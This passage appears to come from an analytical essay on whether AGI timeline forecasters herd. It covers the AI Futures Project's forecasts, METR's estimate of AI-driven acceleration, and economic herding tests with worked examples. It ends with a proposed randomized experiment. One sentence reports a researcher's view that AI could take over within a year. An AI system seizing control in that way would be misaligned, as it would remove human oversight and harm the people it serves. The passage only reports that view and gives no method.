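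Lifland, quoted by the AI Futures Project, attributes much of his remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo to intuition. Kokotajlo finds it natural that current progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, whereas Lifland expects it to take longer. They also differ on how fast AI improves at choosing promising research, the model's most important number for what happens afterwards. Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. They still disagree while using the same model, but sharing it exposes them to the same errors. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that when the team replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, the new one put full automation of coding three to five years later.

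By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was 26 months earlier than Lifland's. The gap had stayed at about two years since January, but the time left until Lifland's median had risen from 1.6 to 2.7 times the time left until Kokotajlo's. They disagreed mostly about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027 and Lifland by June 2027, but their 90% dates were April 2030 and October 2070, respectively.

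In that update, Kokotajlo acknowledges deferring to others on one estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, after an adjustment, implied that coding uplift was doubling every 3.5 months. He used 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly. With 3.5 months, the simple formula would have given a date about six months earlier. Without the deference, the co-authors' forecasts might have been further apart.

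The AI Futures Project's forecasters also faced some pressure to agree. One reader told them that he would not learn much from authors who couldn't convince each other, though another found it interesting that they disagreed despite having similar information. A third pointed out that their two medians for TED-AI were not converging and that the ratio between them was growing. Lifland replied that the ratio was a poor guide, since medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions. He agreed that the persistent gap was somewhat concerning, and a co-author suggested that they discuss it more.

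Less than three months later, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This could look like the result of that discussion, but METR had just published its report on Anthropic. The most aggressive of the team's August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as the report implied by November. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If the chance of arrival is constant over time, those probabilities correspond to medians of about September 2028 and August 2027. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had been four years apart, so a gap of 13 months is a dramatic convergence in calendar time. As a ratio it is about 2.4, almost the same as in April. (A forecast that puts most of the probability in late 2027 and early 2028 would bring the medians closer together still.)

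The convergence also depends heavily on one estimate. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it removed the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the change from the public version. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives an AI speed-up of about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. If METR's guess had been 40%, the figure would have been below 1.4.

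*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who revised their views around the same time. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within a year. They may all be right to treat the report as important, but someone who counts each revision as separate confirmation of short timelines may be counting METR's estimate several times.

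### Who counts as a named forecaster

Besides the models, Epoch AI's review covered five forecasts based on judgment, with medians of 2039 (Metaculus), 2040 (Cotra), 2043 (Samotsvety), 2059 (AI Impacts) and 2060 (Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy). Their interquartile range is 19 years, but this depends heavily on which forecasters are included.

| Forecasts included | Range (years) | IQR (years) |
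|---|---|---|
| All five | 21 | 19 |
| Without Karnofsky | 20 | 7 |
| Without Samotsvety | 21 | 20 |
| Without Cotra and Karnofsky, both of Open Philanthropy | 20 | 10 |
| All five and Kokotajlo's 2027 | 33 | 16 |

Leaving out Karnofsky's forecast alone cuts the interquartile range (IQR) by more than half. Epoch AI left out Kokotajlo's forecast because he had explained it in less detail. That is a reasonable rule for a review of methods, but it removed the earliest date. Adding his forecast widens the full range by 12 years and narrows the IQR by 3 years.

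The five forecasts were not independent. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the same review, and Lifland described his 2021 view as roughly similar to Karnofsky's. Adding Lifland's 2060 forecast to the list would include another opinion based partly on Cotra's model.

In later years, the spread within small groups of named people depends just as much on who is included. Removing Erdil cuts the 2023 range from 36 years to 9, and removing Kokotajlo instead cuts it to 27. In August 2026 Halstead gave his first median for the Automated Coder, which lay between those of his two co-authors. Adding it lowered the group's standard deviation from 18 months to 13, although the other two medians did not change. Counting the whole team as one forecaster would leave no spread to measure.

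Forecasters with short timelines probably also publish more often, because someone who expects AGI in two years has more reason to check the forecast every few months than someone who expects it in 40. Suppose ten people have medians of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 years away, and each publishes again after a tenth of their remaining time has passed. Only the first three are certain to publish within any given year, and their medians span 6 years instead of 27. A reader who follows recent posts would see closer agreement than exists among all ten.

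The record fits this pattern. The AI Futures Project published four sets of forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026, while Erdil's median of 40 years had no visible update. Mowshowitz's roundup includes a section on sceptics, but a calculation of the spread leaves out those who object to the argument without naming a date.

Cotra has kept publishing forecasts, but without a median arrival date. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year at 10% and the chance of AI that dominates top experts at 5%. Some other forecasters, including ones she considers more bullish than herself, told her that the 10% seemed a bit high, which pulled her toward a lower estimate. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on the same blog, that 10% felt about right again. METR's measurement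 of Claude Opus 4.6 had pulled her back up, because it put the model's time horizon at around 12 hours when her median for the whole year was 24.

The people on these lists often have private conversations of this kind. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction about a 6% chance, and its acknowledgements list Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%, and noted that the numbers could change on reflection. A table that lists Redwood's forecasts alongside those of Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland would therefore contain fewer than four independent opinions.

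## Herding tests that do not rely on spread alone

Copying and learning both bring forecasts closer together, but they produce different errors. A forecaster who gives the consensus too much weight will tend to err towards it, and anyone can check for this once the outcome is known. Economists have used this idea to build several tests for forecasts of company earnings, economic growth and exchange rates.

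### Which side of the outcome forecasts fall on

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduces a test that uses only whether each forecast was above or below the consensus, and above or below the outcome. Suppose a website shows a consensus forecast of 50% for the best year-end score on an AI benchmark, and a forecaster reports an honest median of 60%. This forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to end up above or below 60%. If such forecasters judge the odds correctly, forecasts above the consensus will overshoot the outcome half the time, and forecasts below it will undershoot half the time.

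A forecaster who herds might report 55% instead of 60%. If 60% would be too high half the time, and the outcome lands between the two figures one time in ten, then 55% will be too high only 40% of the time. A forecaster who anti-herds and reports 65% will be too high more than half the time.

To run the test, an analyst leaves out forecasts that exactly match the consensus or the outcome and calculates:

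S = ½ × (share of high forecasts that overshoot + share of low forecasts that undershoot)

"High" and "low" mean above and below the consensus. S is 0.5 without herding, lower with herding and higher with anti-herding. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2018) gives the standard error of S in large samples as ¼ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of high and low forecasts.

Suppose 200 invented forecasts come from many different questions, with 120 above the consensus and 80 below it. If 48 of the 120 overshoot the outcome (40%) and 36 of the 80 undershoot it (45%), S is the average of these two rates, 0.425. With a standard error of 0.036, S is just far enough below 0.5 to count as evidence of herding at the 5% level.

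Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. If AI progress speeds up and most scores beat expectations, perhaps only 25% of the high forecasts will overshoot, but 75% of the low ones will undershoot, and S will still be 0.5. Reasonable deference doesn't lower S either, because an honest median already includes whatever the forecaster has learned from other people. S falls below 0.5 only when people defer more than they should. The imitation weight w in the no-herding benchmark can't separate reasonable deference from excessive deference.

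Bernhardt and colleagues found that financial analysts anti-herd: their forecasts moved too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, applied the test to more than 20,000 forecasts of how many homes builders would start. They found anti-herding in all three countries, with S significantly above 0.5. In Canada and the United States, stronger anti-herding went with less accurate forecasts.

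The test needs a consensus that forecasters could have seen before they answered. An analyst who uses the survey's own median will always get an S of at least 0.5. If the outcome is above the median, every forecast below the median undershoots, and if the outcome is below the median, every forecast above the median overshoots. In either case, one of the two shares is 100%, however much forecasters copied each other.

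### How much analysts exaggerate

S gives the direction of the bias but not its size. To estimate the size, Zitzewitz (2001), in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, in effect compared how far forecasts were from the consensus with how far outcomes were from it. Let C be the consensus, E an analyst's honest estimate, F the published forecast and A the outcome. Suppose the analyst multiplies every difference from the consensus by b:

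F − C = b × (E − C)

If honest estimates are right on average, A − C on average equals E − C, which is (F − C) ÷ b. So a regression of A − C on F − C (the straight line that best predicts the first from the second) has a slope of 1/b. A slope of 1 means honest reporting, a steeper slope means herding, and a shallower one means exaggeration.

Zitzewitz found that equity analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4, which corresponds to a slope of 0.42. If the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share and an analyst publishes $1.24, readers should expect about $1.10. In the benchmark model, where b equals 1 − w, a factor of 2.4 would mean an imitation weight of −1.4.

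Analysts can exaggerate and still influence one another. In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) separated this influence from news that reached several analysts at once. When one analyst issued a forecast above another's latest one, the second analyst raised theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. More reputable analysts had more influence, but Cohn and Juergens found no evidence that career concerns caused herding or anti-herding.

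### Noise that looks like strategy

Clements objects that noise can produce the same results as strategic behavior. He uses "noise" to mean anything that moves a forecast without making it more accurate, such as a poor model or too much trust in a private hunch.

Suppose forecasters all share an honest estimate of 50, which is also the consensus, and each adds random noise before answering. Any forecast above 50 is above it only because its noise was positive, so it will probably exceed the outcome. If the noise varies as much as the outcome does around 50, S will be 0.75, even though nobody has reacted to anyone else's forecast.

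Noise distorts the regression too. When published differences from the consensus are part real information and part noise, the slope equals the share of their variance that comes from information. Analysts who never deliberately exaggerated would still appear to exaggerate by a factor of 2.4 if the variance of their noise was 1.4 times that of their information.

Other herding tests check whether forecasters who were above the consensus in one round revise down in the next. Noise biases these tests towards finding herding. If a forecast has large positive noise in the first round, the noise will usually be smaller in the second, so the forecast falls back towards the consensus even without herding. The same noisy forecasts can therefore suggest anti-herding in one test and herding in another. When Clements applied several tests to American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013,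 he found little evidence of either. He concluded that the forecasters differed mainly for reasons specific to each of them.

In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a recent European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt found a similar conflict between tests. They studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar between 1995 and 2024, typically with 40 to 50 forecasters for each major currency. Revision tests suggested herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, which forecasters may not have seen before answering. With an earlier consensus, the figure fell to 44%. In a test based on forecast errors, 51% of cases showed neither herding nor anti-herding, and anti-herding was more common than herding in the rest. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to varied opinions and noise. Accounting for measures of uncertainty,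 from market volatility to geopolitical risk, barely changed the results, even though people might be expected to copy more when they are unsure.

An experiment with hidden forecasts shows that the exaggeration factor can be misleading. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) worked with Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. For randomly chosen companies and users, they hid the page that showed other users' forecasts. Their regression results imply an exaggeration factor of about 3.8 for these blind forecasts and 1.8 for forecasts by users who could open the page. The blind users could hardly have been exaggerating their difference from a consensus they couldn't see. They lacked the information in the consensus, so more of their difference from it was error.

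### When everyone is wrong together

Another test compares the spread of forecasts with the error of their average. *Experts' earning forecasts*, a paper on herding, defines both for the 11 or so analysts who follow a typical American company. If 11 analysts made independent errors, most of the errors would cancel, and the expected squared error of the average would be one-eleventh of the variance between the analysts. A squared error several times larger than that variance suggests that their errors had a common cause. The analysts might have herded around a mistaken early forecast, or all read the same misleading company statement.

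Barron and colleagues, whose model underlies the no-herding benchmark, show how to estimate the common part of the error. Let D be the variance between forecasters, SE the expected squared error of their average forecast, and N the number of forecasters:

- Common uncertainty: C = SE − D ÷ N
- Total uncertainty: V = C + D
- Common share: ρ = C ÷ V

D ÷ N is the individual error that remains after averaging, so subtracting it leaves the error that everyone shares. If each forecaster's private information is equally precise, their shared information has precision C ÷ V² and each forecaster's private information has precision D ÷ V².

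Suppose ten people forecast many benchmark scores. The standard deviation between them is 6 percentage points and their average typically misses by 7, so D is 36 and SE is 49. C is then 45.4 and V is 81.4, which makes the common share 56%. If each person had instead moved halfway to the group's average before answering, D would fall to 9, SE would stay at 49, and the common share would rise to 84%. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the group had little private information, because its members had left much of it out of their forecasts.

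Barron and colleagues call the effect of herding on their measures an open issue. They also say researchers must pool many observations, because D and SE are expected values and a single error could be mostly luck.

Ferderer and Freedman compared changes in spread and error, and argued that the Blue Chip forecasters herded because closer agreement went with larger consensus errors at horizons of 18 to 24 months.

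But shared evidence can produce the same pattern. In the model of Barron and colleagues, the squared error of a large group's average is h ÷ (h + s)², where h is the precision of the shared information and s is the precision of each person's private information. If s is 1 and h rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the variance between forecasters falls from 0.64 to 0.44, while the squared error of their average rises from 0.16 to 0.22. Each person becomes more accurate, but they all rely more on the same evidence, so averaging removes less of their error. The error of the average rises with h only while h is less than s.

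### Changing the number of forecasters

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) tests for herding without using outcomes. It relies on a result from game theory that, as the number of forecasters grows, their spread falls if each gains by matching the others and rises if each gains by standing apart. One possible reason is that each forecaster is part of the group's average. In a group of two, each person's distance from the average is only half the distance between the two. In a group of 20, it is 95% of their distance from the average of the other 19. A penalty for straying from the group's average therefore matters more in a large group.

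Companies that attract more analysts may differ in other ways, so the study looked at mergers between brokerages. A merged brokerage often needs only one analyst for a company both firms used to cover, which reduces the number of forecasters for reasons unrelated to that company's prospects. The study found strong evidence of an incentive to herd, especially for companies that few analysts had covered.

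Zitzewitz found exaggeration in the same database of analysts' forecasts, I/B/E/S. Noise might explain the conflict. It creates false signs of exaggeration in his kind of test, but probably not in one based on mergers, because a merger shouldn't change how noisy the remaining analysts' forecasts are.

Nothing like a merger has happened to AGI forecasters. Metaculus' strong question gained more than 400 forecasters between December 2024 and mid-2026, but AI news probably attracted many of them, and the same news would have changed people's forecast dates. A survey organizer could run a proper test by randomly assigning people to groups of 5 or 20, telling them their group's size and rewarding everyone in the same way.

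### What resolved AI questions show

AGI forecasts can't be scored yet, so analysts can apply the outcome-based tests only to other AI questions. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran the most useful scored survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, for the website AI Digest from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents forecast AI progress to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later published the results. About a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

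| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human reference score of 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
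| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and its interval figure may refer to the old number.

Overall, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. If people had made one another overconfident, their intervals would probably have missed more often. The FrontierMath answers are also hard to reconcile with strong herding. The median was within a point of the outcome, yet 31 of the 132 intervals missed the outcome. Those 31 people disagreed with the group enough to put their whole interval on one side of a nearly correct median.

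Neither publication gives the variance between respondents, which is needed to estimate the common share properly, but the median's error can be calculated. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, its root-mean-square error was 12 points. With hundreds of respondents, D ÷ N is close to zero, so a standard deviation of 25 points between respondents would imply a common share of about 20%, and one of 6 points would imply about 80%. Even if the standard deviation were known exactly, the estimate would be very uncertain because it rests on only four outcomes. Cybench alone accounts for two-thirds of the squared error, and the 95% interval for the root-mean-square error runs from about 7 to 35 points.

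The survey gave respondents two figures that were too low, which could partly explain the largest underestimates without any copying. It listed the best Cybench score as 35% because the organizers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. It also gave the AI companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, based on an old figure for OpenAI, when the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Respondents who never saw one another's answers could have made the same mistake by starting from these numbers. The old revenue figure wasn't the only problem, though, since Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct total would have given only $19.2 billion.

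Shared evidence also moved everyone's forecasts partway through the survey. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. The announcement alone could explain why respondents as a group went from underestimating progress to overestimating it.

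Todd scored forecasts for the following year and a half and found a more consistent error. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the total was already $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 was 32%, higher than most people's, but the best score was 94% by September.

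Nearly everyone forecast progress that was too slow, so the common error was large. But this could have happened without any herding. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to its earlier rate, and Todd says he made his own early mistakes because he often forecast something halfway between. Many others could have read the same ambiguous trend in the same cautious way.

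Dates are harder to score than benchmark results. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. But an analyst who scores only milestones that AI has already reached will find many more dates that were too late than too early, because a forecast of 2030, for example, can't yet turn out to be too early. A fair comparison uses every milestone in the survey and checks how much probability each person gave to its arrival by now. AI Impacts' anonymized answers from 2022 and 2023 would allow this for individual researchers.

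Metaculus has better data for the test of Bernhardt and colleagues than a one-off survey can provide, because its records could show each forecast on a resolved numerical question alongside the community prediction visible at the time. Hoga and Lehmann obtained such records for yes-or-no questions. Researchers who obtained them for numerical questions could calculate S for questions about benchmark scores, leaving out the early period when the site hides the community prediction.

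Even a clear result would apply only partly to AGI dates. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the research benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people such as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil can agree about future benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for AGI. Short-term questions could show whether forecasters defer too much to a visible consensus, but forecasters may defer more on AGI, where they have less direct evidence and will wait years to learn whether they were right.

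### An experiment on AGI forecasts

An experiment could measure imitation in AGI forecasts without waiting for AGI. The Estimize study is the closest precedent. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one that another user, who could see the page of forecasts, made within 24 hours. For 103 company earnings reports, the average of the blind forecasts was the more accurate one 62 times. Chance alone would produce a result that good about 2% of the time. (Da and Huang report a far smaller probability, which a simple binomial test doesn't reproduce.)

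In a pilot covering 13 of those reports, users could revise their blind forecasts as soon as the page reappeared. On average, they moved 53% of the way to the consensus, and the average forecast became significantly less accurate in 10 of the 13 cases. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts by default.

Collecting first answers privately matters because early forecasts otherwise get too much weight. Suppose three people forecast in turn, and the second and third each give half the weight to their own information and half to the average of the earlier forecasts. The first person's information makes up 62.5% of the average of the three forecasts, and the third person's makes up about 17%.

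A version for AGI could work like this:

1. The organizers recruit a fixed panel and ask everyone about the same milestone in the same words.
2. Before seeing any other answers, each person gives the probability that the milestone will arrive before 2100 and a full distribution of dates in case it does.
3. For each person, the organizers pick ten other panel members at random and calculate the median of their central dates. A coin flip decides whether the person sees it.
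4. Everyone gives a second full distribution, including the people who saw nothing.
5. The same people repeat the exercise several months later.

Every number on display is genuine, but it varies by chance from person to person. The analyst can therefore estimate the effect of the display from:

Second date = a + k × displayed date + c × first date

All dates are expressed as logarithms of the time remaining, and k is the weight people give to the forecast they see. The pilot on Estimize could not fully separate this weight from noise, because an unusually high or low first answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even when people ignore the forecast. In this design, each person sees a randomly chosen date, so noise in the first answers doesn't bias k.

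AI Impacts' 2023 data can be used to estimate roughly how large the panel must be. With a median of 20 years and a standard deviation of 0.95 between respondents on the logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the displayed medians would be between 14 and 28 years away. If unrelated changes of mind have a standard deviation of 0.4, the organizers would need about 250 people who see a median to have an 80% chance of detecting a k of 0.2. Because a coin flip decides who sees one, the full panel would need about 500 people.

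Forecasters who don't see a median provide a no-herding benchmark that doesn't depend on a model. They are exposed to the same AI news as the forecasters who do, so any extra convergence among those who saw a median must come from seeing it.

A positive k shows influence, which may be reasonable. To detect herding, the organizers could add questions that resolve within a year, then calculate which weight on others' forecasts would have made the second answers most accurate. If the best weight was 0.3 and people used 0.5, they deferred too much. For AGI itself, the organizers could show some people the median of ten forecasters who worked independently, and others the median of ten who had all relied on the same report. The second median contains less information, so if both groups moved equally far towards the median they saw, the second group would be treating one report as if it were ten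 independent forecasts.

Full distributions would show how imitation affects confidence, which existing work disagrees about. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, a theoretical paper, predicts that experts who herd will give central values that are too similar and distributions that are too wide. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, however, students became more confident after seeing other people's estimates. If the theory is right about AGI forecasters, the benchmark model will overestimate imitation, because wider distributions will make forecasters seem to have learned less from shared evidence.

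The organizers could also tell a random half of the panel that their second answers will appear under their names. If those people moved closer to the displayed median than the others did, they would probably be protecting their reputations.

The experiment can't undo copying that happened before it began. Many panel members will already know roughly what dates Metaculus or *AI 2027* gives for AGI, and their first answers may reflect this. After collecting everyone's first answer and before showing them anything, the organizers should therefore ask which AGI forecasts they remember and what dates those gave.
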